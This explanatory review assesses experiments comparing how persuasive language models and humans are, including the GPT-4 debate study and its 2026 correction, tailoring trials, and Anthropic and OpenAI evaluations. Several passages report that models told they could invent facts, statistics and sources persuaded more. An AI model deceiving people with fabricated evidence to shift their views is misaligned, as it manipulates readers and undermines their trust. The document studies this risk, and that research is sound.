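# How well the evidence supports claims that language models persuade as well as or better than humans

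## What it means to say a language model persuades better than a person

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so a user can ask it to write an essay in favour of a tax or to argue for the tax with someone who opposes it.

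Since 2023, researchers have compared how well language models and people change someone's mind. Two of the better-known studies are *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first, participants debated either a person or an OpenAI model. The second describes a series of contests between AI and champion debaters or professional canvassers. In all this work, "the model persuades better" means that the model's average result was higher than the human average under conditions the researchers chose.

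Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, treat persuasion fairly broadly, as a deliberate attempt to change what another party thinks or does by using communication to influence how that party reasons and decides. This includes both open argument from evidence and manipulation, such as planting a false belief.

Whether a language model persuades better than a person matters to political campaigns, charities and AI developers. Campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and volunteers hold two-way text conversations with voters. A model that matched a good volunteer could talk to far more voters at once. Charities compete for donors with written appeals, so more persuasive appeals could raise more money. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful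 manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing, and developers now test for manipulation before release, according to Dementaviciute and colleagues. To judge that risk from a finding that a model is better or no better than humans at persuasion, developers need to know which humans it was compared with.

### One experiment, step by step

The design that Hackenburg and colleagues used for policy questions is close to a textbook case. A persuadee, the participant whose view the researchers measure, first rated a policy stance on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged into one agreement score. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to a human persuader, a model instructed to persuade, or an active control. The control was a chat with a model about a neutral, non-political topic, which gave people a similar experience without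 persuasive content. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or a model. The pair exchanged two to ten turns of text, and the persuadee then rated the stance again.

Suppose every group starts at an average of 50 on a 0–100 scale. Afterwards the control group averages 51, the group that talked to humans 56, and the group that talked to the model 59. The humans caused an attitude change of 56 − 51 = 5 percentage points (pp) and the model caused one of 59 − 51 = 8 pp, so the model's advantage is 3 pp. A percentage point is one point on the scale, or one penny where the outcome is a donation out of £1. An average shift of 3 pp could come from everybody moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it does not mean that three people in a hundred changed sides.

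The control group's views shifted by a point although nobody tried to change them. People's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and 15 minutes of pleasant chat may make them more agreeable. Subtracting the control group's shift from the treatment group's removes these effects.

Random assignment matters even more. If persuadees picked their own partners, curious and open-minded people might choose the model more often, and their openness would be mistaken for the model's persuasiveness. With random assignment, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, so a difference at the end comes from the partner unless it is due to chance or, as Axelsson (2025) notes in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, to systematic loss of data. For example, if people who find human typing slow quit before the second rating,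 those who remain in the human-partner group no longer represent everyone assigned to it.

In practice researchers seldom subtract raw averages. They fit a regression, an equation that estimates several influences at once. The one that Hackenburg and colleagues used for policy attitudes is, in outline:

rating after = rating before + issue + group + persuader + persuadee

The "group" term measures the persuasive effect, which is how far ratings in the human or model condition are above those in the control. "Rating before" adjusts for differences in where people started, which makes the estimate more precise. The "persuader" term allows for some humans being more persuasive than others. Without it, a thousand conversations held by twenty canvassers would count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about what canvassers can do.

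Many of these experiments are preregistered. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes the practice as fixing the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan where others can find it before seeing any outcomes, and then reporting everything that was planned. For example, a team that commits to comparing the model with human persuaders on a 0–100 rating taken straight after the conversation cannot switch later to whichever of six measures favored the model. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* that preregistration does not repair a poor design. If the human persuaders were bored, for instance, a preregistered experiment still compares the model only with bored persuaders.

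### Three claims that people run together

An experiment like this can support the claim that the model persuades at all, that it persuades as well as humans do, or that it persuades better. Each claim needs different evidence.

To test whether a model persuades at all, researchers compare people exposed to its messages with a control group. This comparison doesn't require human persuaders, so a shift of 8 percentage points over the control group doesn't show what a human persuader would have achieved.

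To show that the model persuades better than humans, researchers compare the two directly. The control group's result cancels out, since (59 − 51) − (56 − 51) = 59 − 56. A study with no control group can therefore show that a model outperformed people, but not that it changed anyone's views. The same 3 pp gap would appear if the model had no effect and the human persuaders annoyed their readers, pushing them 3 pp the wrong way.

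The same gap is a bigger problem for the claim that language models persuade as well as people. Axelsson observes that if a medical trial finds two treatments alike but has no placebo or waiting-list group, neither treatment may work. Similarly, a model and a person could appear equally persuasive because neither persuades anyone.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Any experiment of this kind samples a limited number of people, so its estimate has a margin of error, usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. For example, a study might estimate the model's advantage at 3 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 5. Loosely, the interval covers the possible true values that fit the data reasonably well. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that, strictly, the 95% describes the method.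 If researchers ran very many valid studies and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, although any single interval either contains it or does not.

By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which corresponds to a P value below 0.05. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference and every other assumption of the analysis held.

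A small trial that finds no significant difference between a model and humans has not shown that they are equally persuasive. In an invented trial with 200 persuadees in each group, the model leads the humans by 1 pp, and individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread around the average) of 25 points. The 95% interval for the model's lead runs from −3.9 to 5.9 pp, which includes zero, so the result is not significant. But if the humans' effect was 5 pp, as in the earlier example, the model's could be anything from about 1 pp to about 11 pp, so the trial shows very little about how the two compare.

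What would show it is an equivalence test. No finite sample can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so researchers name in advance the smallest difference that would matter, the equivalence margin, and ask whether they can rule out anything larger. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 pp, one test tries to reject the possibility that the humans are ahead by 3 or more, and the other tries to reject the possibility that the model is. If both succeed, the difference lies inside the margin. The same check works by eye: the 90% interval must fall wholly between −3 and +3. (It is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test allows itself a 5% error at its own end.)

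Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. All the numbers below are invented, and the spread is always 25 points.

| Persuadees per group | Model's lead (pp) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Reading, with a margin of 3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | −3.9 to 5.9 | −3.1 to 5.1 | Undetermined |
| 1,950 | 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 2.3 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
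| 7,800 | 1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Model ahead, and equivalent |
| 1,250 | 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Model ahead, not equivalent |

In the third row, the model's lead is real but too small to matter by the standard the researchers set.

The conclusion then depends on the margin, and a wide one makes equality easy to claim. With a margin of 6 pp, a model that persuaded nobody could count as equal to humans whose effect was 5 pp. Axelsson describes a common safeguard from medicine, which caps the margin at half the lower end of the confidence interval for the established treatment's effect over control. If the interval for the human effect started at 4 pp, the margin could be at most 2 pp. He also argues that a field that treats a lead of a certain size as meaningful should not call the same gap negligible when it claims equality.

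Confirming equivalence within a narrower margin takes more participants. Lakens calculates that, to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero, a study needs 70 people per group for a margin of half a standard deviation and 1,713 per group for a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation. On the scale used above, a tenth of a standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points.

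The common phrase "as well as or better than humans" is what statisticians call a non-inferiority claim, which differs from both superiority and equivalence. It needs only one of the two tests, the one that rules out a human lead as large as the margin. The results in the last three rows of the table pass this test, and the result in the first row does not.

Careless execution biases these tests toward finding that models and people persuade equally well. If readers skim the messages, a skilled persuader and an unskilled one will get similar scores.

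Greenland and colleagues also warn against comparing the statistical significance of two results instead of their effects, and their arithmetic applies directly to persuasion studies. If humans and a model each beat the control by exactly 3 percentage points, but the standard error (the uncertainty of the estimate) is 2 for the humans and 1 for the model, the P values are 0.13 and 0.003. A careless reader might conclude that the model persuaded people and the humans did not, although the two did equally well. This mistake is a real risk in this field because model conversations cost little and human persuaders must be paid, so the model's group can easily be larger and its estimate more precise.

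### Odds ratios and Hedges' g

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether the persuadee ends up agreeing, researchers often report an odds ratio instead of percentage points. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. If 150 of 200 people agree after talking to the model and 100 of 200 agree after talking to a human, the odds of agreeing are 3 (150 to 50) with the model and 1 (100 to 100) with the human, so the odds ratio is 3.

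A report of "200% higher odds" can describe a 50% rise in the number of people who agree. If 150 of 200 people agree in one group and 100 of 200 in another, the odds are three times as high in the first group, but only one and a half times as many people agree. *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference* (Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou, 2023) uses the same figures for hospital readmissions and shows that the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities diverge when the event is common. When the counts are 15 and 10 out of 200, the ratio of probabilities is still 1.5, and the odds ratio is only slightly higher.

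Hedges' g allows comparison between studies that used different scales. It divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, so a lead of 3 pp with a standard deviation of 25 points gives a g of about 0.12. It also shrinks the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate standardized differences. *PERMUTOOLS*, a paper on a statistics package, gives the correction factor as roughly 1 − 3/(4n − 9), where n is the sample size. This reduces g by about 4% for 20 people and almost nothing for several hundred. One drawback is that g depends on how varied the participants are, so the same 3 pp lead yields a larger g among people who already think alike.

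### The choices behind a result

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) set out to pool the studies that compare models with humans, but found setups so different that they describe the results as rarely comparable. Dementaviciute and colleagues also object that broad claims about a model's persuasiveness are often based on narrow tasks. The seven choices that matter most are the model, its prompt, the human baseline, the format, the topic, the outcome and the delay before the last measurement. A claim that holds only when all seven stay the same does not generalize beyond one experiment.

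A finding about persuasion applies to a model and its prompt together, because the same model writes differently when instructed to supply facts than when instructed to tell a story. Some models also refuse certain tasks. If researchers score a refusal as zero persuasion, the average reflects both how often the model refuses and how persuasive it is when it complies.

The human baseline is the people or human-written texts that a model is compared with. It can be a crowd worker paid by the hour, a champion debater, or an old pamphlet whose author wasn't writing for the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, warns that the baseline is artificially low if researchers don't properly equip or motivate the people in it. It asks developers to disclose how much time people had, what resources they could use and how the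 researchers motivated them, and this advice applies equally to persuasion studies.

Studies of persuasion use two formats. In some, persuadees read a static message, a single text to which they cannot reply. Others are interactive, with several turns in which the persuader can answer an objection or drop an argument that isn't working. A persuader that does better in one format will not necessarily do better in the other.

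Topic matters partly because rating scales have a maximum. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, so a popular stance leaves little room for any persuader to show an advantage. Hölbling and colleagues distinguish between attitudes, intentions and behaviour as outcomes. They note that some studies measure only perceived message effectiveness, which is how persuasive readers judge a message to be, and readers can find an essay compelling without changing their opinion.

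Most of these measurements come minutes after the attempt. Retention is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later survey. If a model's effect falls from 8 percentage points to 2 after a month, its retention is 25%. If the humans' effect falls from 5 points to 2 over the same month, the two effects are then equal, even though the model's was larger at first.

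## The GPT-4 debate experiment and its correction

In May 2025, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West published *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In their experiment, people debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The main result was that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, when it had a few personal facts about its opponent. In September 2026 the four researchers corrected one comparison in the paper. The main result still stands, but the correction removed the statistical support for the idea that the personal facts gave GPT-4 its advantage.

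### How the debates worked

The researchers recruited 900 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, between December 2023 and April 2024. Each person took part in one debate, earned about $3 and typically finished in 16 minutes. Everyone first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation in a survey. Every five minutes, software assigned an opponent to each person who was ready. It also drew a topic at random, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and told each person which side to argue.

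Before learning their side, participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again.

The researchers varied three things independently in a 2 × 2 × 3 factorial design. The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, and either saw the participant's survey answers or did not. The topic came from one of three groups, based on how strongly people tend to feel about it. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates, for a total of 600.

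Half of those debates were between two people and half were between a person and GPT-4, so the 600 debates took 900 participants. The main regression includes only 750 of them. In human debates with personalization, one person saw the other's survey answers and the other did not. The researchers left out the 150 ratings from people who saw the answers, because their opponents had no such information to persuade them with. In human debates without personalization, both people's ratings count, since each person was trying to persuade the other under the same conditions.

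The researchers assigned sides at random, so a rise in agreement with the proposition is a success for an opponent who argued for it and a failure for one who argued against it. They therefore adjusted the scores so that higher always means closer to the opponent's side. If the participant argued for the proposition, the new score is 6 minus the rating, and if they argued against it, the rating stays as it is. For example, someone who argued for school uniforms and went from 4 to 3 gets new scores of 2 and 3, a move of one point toward the opponent. The same drop for someone who argued against uniforms is a move of one point away from the opponent.

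Because sides were assigned this way, a person who liked school uniforms may have had to argue against them while the opponent argued for what that person already believed. A person who started at 5 had no room to move toward the opponent. The human persuaders also often had to defend positions they didn't hold, which might have made them less persuasive. The researchers checked this by keeping only opponents who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal information still did better than humans, with 122.8% higher odds, but the 95% interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. This is some evidence that the lead isn't just an effect of half-hearted human debaters, but the interval is too wide to show much about the size of the lead.

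### From an odds ratio to "64.4% of the time"

The table gives the main results. Each row compares one type of opponent with an ordinary human opponent who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Persuadees | Change in odds of a higher flipped score | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 | reference | | |
| Human with personal information | 150 | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
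| GPT-4 | 150 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with personal information | 150 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |

The odds here are the chance of finishing above a given point on the scale divided by the chance of finishing at or below it. A five-point scale can be split this way in four places. After adjusting for where people started, the regression estimates how much the type of opponent multiplies the odds, using the same multiplier for all four splits. For GPT-4 with personal information, the multiplier is 1.812.

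Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human finish at 4 or 5, on the opponent's side of neutral. Their odds of doing so are 40/60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.208, which convert to a probability of 1.208/2.208. So in this invented case, "81.2% higher odds" means that about 55% of people finish there instead of 40%.

The 64.4% comes from the same multiplier: 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It can be understood by pairing one person who debated GPT-4 with one who debated a human. With the figures above, only the person who debated GPT-4 finished at 4 or 5 in 0.547 × 0.6 = 32.8% of pairs, and only the person who debated a human did in 0.453 × 0.4 = 18.1%. In the other 49.1% of pairs, both did or neither did. Among the 50.9% of pairs in which exactly one person finished at 4 or 5, that person had debated GPT-4 in 32.8/50.9 = 64.4% of cases.

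The percentage leaves out ties, which make up nearly half of all pairs in this example, so GPT-4 is ahead in about a third of pairs, not two-thirds. The paper includes the qualification ("given that they were not equally persuasive"), but it is easy to miss. The conversion is also exact only when the outcome has two categories. With five categories and answers spread evenly across them, an odds ratio of 1.812 would give about 62%.

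Scimex's 2025 news summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, misreported the figure, saying that GPT-4 was "64% more persuasive than human opponents". GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs with a winner, which is about 14 percentage points above the 50% expected in an even contest.

### Most of the gap came from people digging in

The researchers also ran an ordinary linear regression, which treats the steps between ratings as equal. This method suits a five-point scale less well, but its results are easier to picture. Personalized GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further toward its side than human opponents did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points wide, so this is about 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

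GPT-4 persuaded people less than that suggests. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reports the raw averages. People who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while those who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points toward its position. About three-fifths of the 0.36-point gap therefore came from people moving away from their human opponents, and the rest from people moving toward GPT-4.

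The 0.14 gain with personalized GPT-4 could be due to chance, because with 150 people and a standard deviation of 1.18, the margin of error is about 0.19 in either direction. In every other condition, including GPT-4 without personalization, participants' views shifted toward the side they had been told to argue.

The researchers suspect that the format caused some of this hardening. Participants wrote their own case before reading the other side's, and may have convinced themselves in the process. If so, this happened in every condition, and the comparison between GPT-4 and humans is still fair. But the experiment had no control group, such as people who wrote their arguments and never met an opponent. If such a group had hardened by half a point, for example, that would mean every persuader in the study was effective, whereas if it hadn't hardened at all, that would mean the human persuaders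 pushed their opponents further away.

### Strong opinions

To sort the topics by strength of opinion, the researchers had 60 US residents rate a longer list. They averaged how far each topic's ratings lay from neutral, in either direction, and divided the final 30 topics into low-, medium- and high-strength groups of ten. Personalized GPT-4 still did significantly better than humans on the low- and medium-strength topics. On the high-strength topics, its odds were 64.2% higher, but the difference was not significant (interval −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14).

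The data don't support the conclusion that GPT-4's advantage fades when people feel strongly. Each group has only a third of the participants, so its interval is much wider, and 64.2% is not far below the overall 81.2%. In the preregistered analysis, which left out the human debates with personalization, GPT-4's lead was significant in all three groups.

The groups are also odd. In the working paper's topic list, abortion and the death penalty are in the low-strength group, while school uniforms are in the high-strength one. Salvi and colleagues found that the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt, so a "high-strength" debate was often not between people with strong views.

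People whose initial rating was 2 or 4 had 73.3% higher odds of changing it than those who began at neutral, while people at the extremes changed about as often as neutral people did. This counts changes in either direction, so it includes people who moved further from their opponent's position. It therefore measures how settled an opinion was rather than how open it was to the opponent's case.

### GPT-4 without personal information

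Without the survey answers, GPT-4 had 21.9% higher odds than a human opponent, with an interval from −16.2% to +77.3%. The paper calls this "on par" with humans, and its key finding is that GPT-4 does "as well as or better than" humans.

The result doesn't show that plain GPT-4 persuades better than humans, because the interval includes zero, but it doesn't show that they are equal either. The published figures imply a 90% interval from about −11% to +67%, so an equivalence test would succeed only if the researchers treated a 67% difference in odds as negligible. That would be hard to justify when they presented 81.2% as a striking lead.

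The data better support the weaker claim that GPT-4 is not much worse than humans. The 90% interval rules out GPT-4's odds being more than about 11% lower than humans'. The researchers could have claimed non-inferiority if they had committed in advance to a margin of, say, 15%. They didn't set a margin, so non-inferiority is a reasonable reading of the data rather than something they tested.

### What the correction changed

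GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans by a statistically significant margin when it was personalized but not when it wasn't. That alone doesn't show that personalization made the difference, which would require comparing the two GPT-4 groups with each other.

The original paper included that test, reported P = 0.04, and concluded that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the plain version. The same P value had appeared in the 2024 working paper. On 3 September 2026, about two and a half years later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that rerunning the analysis with the correct reference group gives P = 0.0678. Personalized GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher than plain GPT-4's, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now state that this comparison alone cannot establish an added advantage from personalization, and they urge caution in attributing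 personalized GPT-4's lead over humans to personalization rather than to GPT-4's general ability.

The notice attributes the mistake to a calculation error. It mentions no outside reanalysis, although anyone could have rerun the test on the public debate data.

The correction changes the evidence very little. The 48.7% follows from the two figures in the original paper (1.812/1.219 = 1.487), so the best estimate of what personalization adds is the same. Only the stated uncertainty has changed, and the original P value of 0.04, from 150 people per group, was already weak support. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the study lacked the statistical power to detect the difference. That may be right, but low power is equally a reason to doubt that an estimate as large as 48.7% is accurate.

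The corrected paper still claims, with too little caution, that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The information was associated with a 48.7% rise in GPT-4's odds and a 15.7% fall in the humans', a ratio of 1.487/0.843, or about 1.76. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the 95% interval for that ratio between almost exactly 1 and about 3.1, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. The humans also had a harder task, because they had to read a stranger's profile and work out how to use it in the same few minutes they had for writing.

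The experiment also cannot separate the effect of personal information from the effect of being told to persuade, and no reanalysis of the data can fix this. The prompts in the working paper show that plain GPT-4 received a topic, a side and an instruction to write one or two concise sentences per turn, but no instruction to be persuasive. The personalized version received the survey answers and an instruction to use them to craft arguments "more likely to persuade and convince your opponent". Some of the 48.7%, if it is real, could therefore come from the request to persuade. Human participants knew that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible, so the comparison between them and plain GPT-4 may understate what the model could do.

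The 81.2% figure compares a model that had personal data with humans who did not, so it reflects both the change from human to model and the added information. Later papers have often wrongly cited it as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, calls the importance of personalization a consensus, and personalizes all its model-written messages on that basis. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had earlier made much the same mistake in *Tailored Truths*.

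No one appears to have published a direct replication with live human opponents. The study by Timm and colleagues used a similar three-stage debate format with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, but it had only 33 participants and compared the model with written human arguments. The model did best when it combined personalization with made-up statistics, shifting people its way 51% of the time, against 32% for the human texts. The made-up statistics and the model's ability to reply to objections could also explain this difference, so the result can't confirm that personalization made the model more persuasive.

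### Whether tailoring helps

Larger experiments have tested tailoring more directly, by comparing the same model with and without personal information. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 people in the United States. Some people read a message tailored to one to nine facts about them, such as age, religion or party. Others read a generic message or one tailored to incorrect facts. All the prompts told GPT-4 to maximize persuasiveness, which avoids the flaw in the debate experiment.

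Averaged over four policy issues, the generic messages moved people 6.20 percentage points relative to a control group that read nothing, and the correctly tailored messages moved them 4.83. The difference was not significant (P = 0.226), but the P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the added effect of tailoring, so a large benefit seems unlikely. On two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't clearly help either.

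Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved people only 3.12 points, about half as much as generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two experiments on charity appeals. Falsely personalized messages consistently did worst, while correctly personalized ones beat generic ones in only one of the two experiments. Evidently, wrongly tailored messages can be less persuasive than generic ones. A study that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones will therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring, because a campaign that didn't tailor its messages would send a good generic one.

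Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes, or may write for a stereotype of the group's average member. Alternatively, the same argument for a policy may be the best one for nearly everyone. Critics warned against treating the result as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected other experiments to find some benefit.

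Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much the same with GPT-4 in two experiments of about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and one on school teaching. Single messages tailored to a reader's background and views were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The researchers calculate that they could have detected a difference of about 1.5 to 2 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

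These were all single messages, and tailoring might matter more in a conversation, as it seemed to in the debates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested that in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in three experiments in which nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with a model. They personalized replies by putting the person's initial rating and written explanation of it into the prompt, by training the model on conversations that included such data, or by having a second model use the data to pick the most promising of several drafts. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

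Tailoring helps in conversation, but only a little. This is consistent with the debate experiment, whose estimate was imprecise. If an 81.2% rise in odds corresponds to 9 points on a 0–100 scale, as the linear regression suggests, the 48.7% rise attributed to personalization corresponds to about 6 points, with an interval from just below 0 to about 12. The larger experiments measured the same kind of effect far more precisely, and their estimate of 0.43 points is near the bottom of that interval.

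Some evidence does favour tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies and found that political ads matched to readers' personalities were slightly more persuasive. Personality may be a better guide than age or employment status to which arguments a person will like. But *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* tested model-written ads on Meta's platforms and found that tailoring them to demographic groups did not significantly raise engagement, although clicks are a poor measure of persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's arguments to people's bodily signals, also notes that large studies have found tailoring adds little over a strong generic prompt.

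If demographic facts add next to nothing, the results for the two GPT-4 groups in the debate experiment are noisy estimates of nearly the same effect, and the 81.2% is the higher of the two. Averaging them gives GPT-4 roughly 50% higher odds than its human opponents, with an interval from about 10% to 100%. This calculation is approximate, and nobody planned it in advance, but it is a better guess than the headline figure at GPT-4's lead over a Prolific participant with ten minutes to argue an assigned side.

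## AI developers' tests of written arguments

AI developers have also compared their models with people, and the two best-known comparisons used static messages. In April 2024, Esin Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They concluded that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was roughly as persuasive as human writers. That December, OpenAI credited its o1 model with "human-level" persuasion, based partly on arguments from a Reddit forum. Newer models have since replaced those in both tests, so the scores are out of date.

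### How Anthropic set up its test

Durmus and colleagues picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, 56 in all. One was that emotional AI companions should be regulated.

For each claim, three randomly assigned participants each wrote a defense of about 250 words. They could use any style, and the most persuasive writer would earn a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims, using four prompts. The models were told to write a case that would convince a skeptic in the first prompt, to play an expert persuasive writer in the second, and to use logical reasoning in the third. In the fourth, they could make up facts, statistics and sources.

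People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and then rated their support again. Each argument's score was the average change among the three people who read it. The study had 3,832 participants.

As a control, the researchers had people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings barely moved, so people don't change their answers after reading just anything. But this control can't measure that kind of drift on the real topics. Someone with no settled view on space ethics might go along with whatever they have just read, even if they wouldn't deny that water freezes at 0°C to be polite. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their shifts to seem persuadable.

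Politeness of this kind would add equally to the human and model scores, so it would leave the difference between them unchanged but bring their ratio closer to 1. If human texts shift people by 0.50 points and a model's by 0.45, the model seems 90% as persuasive. But if 0.30 of each shift is politeness, the real effects are 0.20 and 0.15, and the model is 75% as persuasive.

Choosing less polarized topics probably raised every score, as intended. Its effect on the comparison between models and humans is harder to predict. Larger shifts in opinion could widen the gap between good and bad writers. But readers who have never thought about a topic have few objections ready, so a competent argument may work nearly as well as an excellent one. The human writers were also probably new to many of the topics, whereas the models' training data would have covered most of them. The result is weak evidence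 of how models and humans would compare on polarized topics such as abortion or gun control.

Each model's published score is the average over its four prompts. If the prompts scored 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the published score would be 0.45. A campaign would test several prompts and use the best one, so the average understates how persuasive the model could be for a determined user. However, the highest of four noisy scores is partly luck, and a fair comparison using only the best prompt would also need the best of the three human authors.

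The average also includes arguments from the prompt that allowed fabrication, which was the most persuasive of the four prompts across the models. Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored lower without it, so made-up evidence may partly explain why its score was close to that of the human writers.

### Whether Claude 3 Opus matched the human writers

The human-written arguments had the highest average score, but the difference between them and second-placed Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Durmus and colleagues described the model as "roughly as persuasive as humans". Axios' headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), omitted "roughly" and applied the finding to all the models, although the other four had scored lower.

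The researchers used t-tests, which test for a difference, and reported no equivalence test. They also adjusted the results for the number of comparisons, since five models and one group of humans make 15 possible pairs. This adjustment is good practice when claiming a difference because it reduces false positives, but it also makes real differences harder to detect and a finding of "no significant difference" more likely.

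By a rough calculation, the study could have missed a human lead of about 0.12 points, or 2 points on a 0–100 scale, which is the 95% margin of error on the difference between human and Claude 3 Opus texts. With three raters per argument, there would be about 500 ratings of human texts and 670 of Claude 3 Opus texts if the model wrote one text per claim and prompt. The calculation also assumes a standard deviation of 1 point, a reasonable guess because most people moved by one point or not at all. The true margin is somewhat wider because ratings of the same text are not independent.

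If the average shift was about half a point, 0.12 points is about a quarter of it. The study could probably rule out that the human writers were twice as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, but not that they were 20% more persuasive. "Roughly as persuasive" is a fair description of this evidence if "roughly" allows for a difference of that size. The evidence gives no support to the claim that Claude 3 Opus was better.

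The human writers were also ordinary participants with a chance at a bonus. Durmus and colleagues note that persuasion experts might have outperformed both these participants and the models.

Among both small and large models, each new generation of Claude scored higher than the last. That trend may not have continued far enough for later models to overtake the human writers, since *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found that making models still larger would add little to the persuasiveness of static messages. The two findings are compatible, because successive Claude generations differed in more than size.

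### OpenAI's percentile against Reddit users

OpenAI compared its models with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion there, such as that guests should take off their shoes by default, and give their reasons. Others then try to talk them out of it. A poster whose view changes awards the successful reply a "delta".

In the test described in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, the company collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or a model reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades.

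The evaluators had not written the posts, and nobody measured their opinions before and after they read the replies. The test therefore measures perceived message effectiveness, even though posters on the forum award a delta to replies that change their minds. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether a "persuasive" human reply had to have earned a delta. Beating replies that had already changed someone's mind would be much more impressive than beating typical ones.

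OpenAI defines a model's percentile as the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. This was about 80–90% for o1 and three other models, including GPT-4o. The percentile measures how often the model's reply gets the higher grade, but not how much higher. Each score in the invented example below is an average over several evaluators.

| Scores of five human replies | Score of every model reply | Model's percentile | Model's lead over the human average |
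|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 3.35 | 80th | 0.15 points |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.5 | 80th | 1.5 points |

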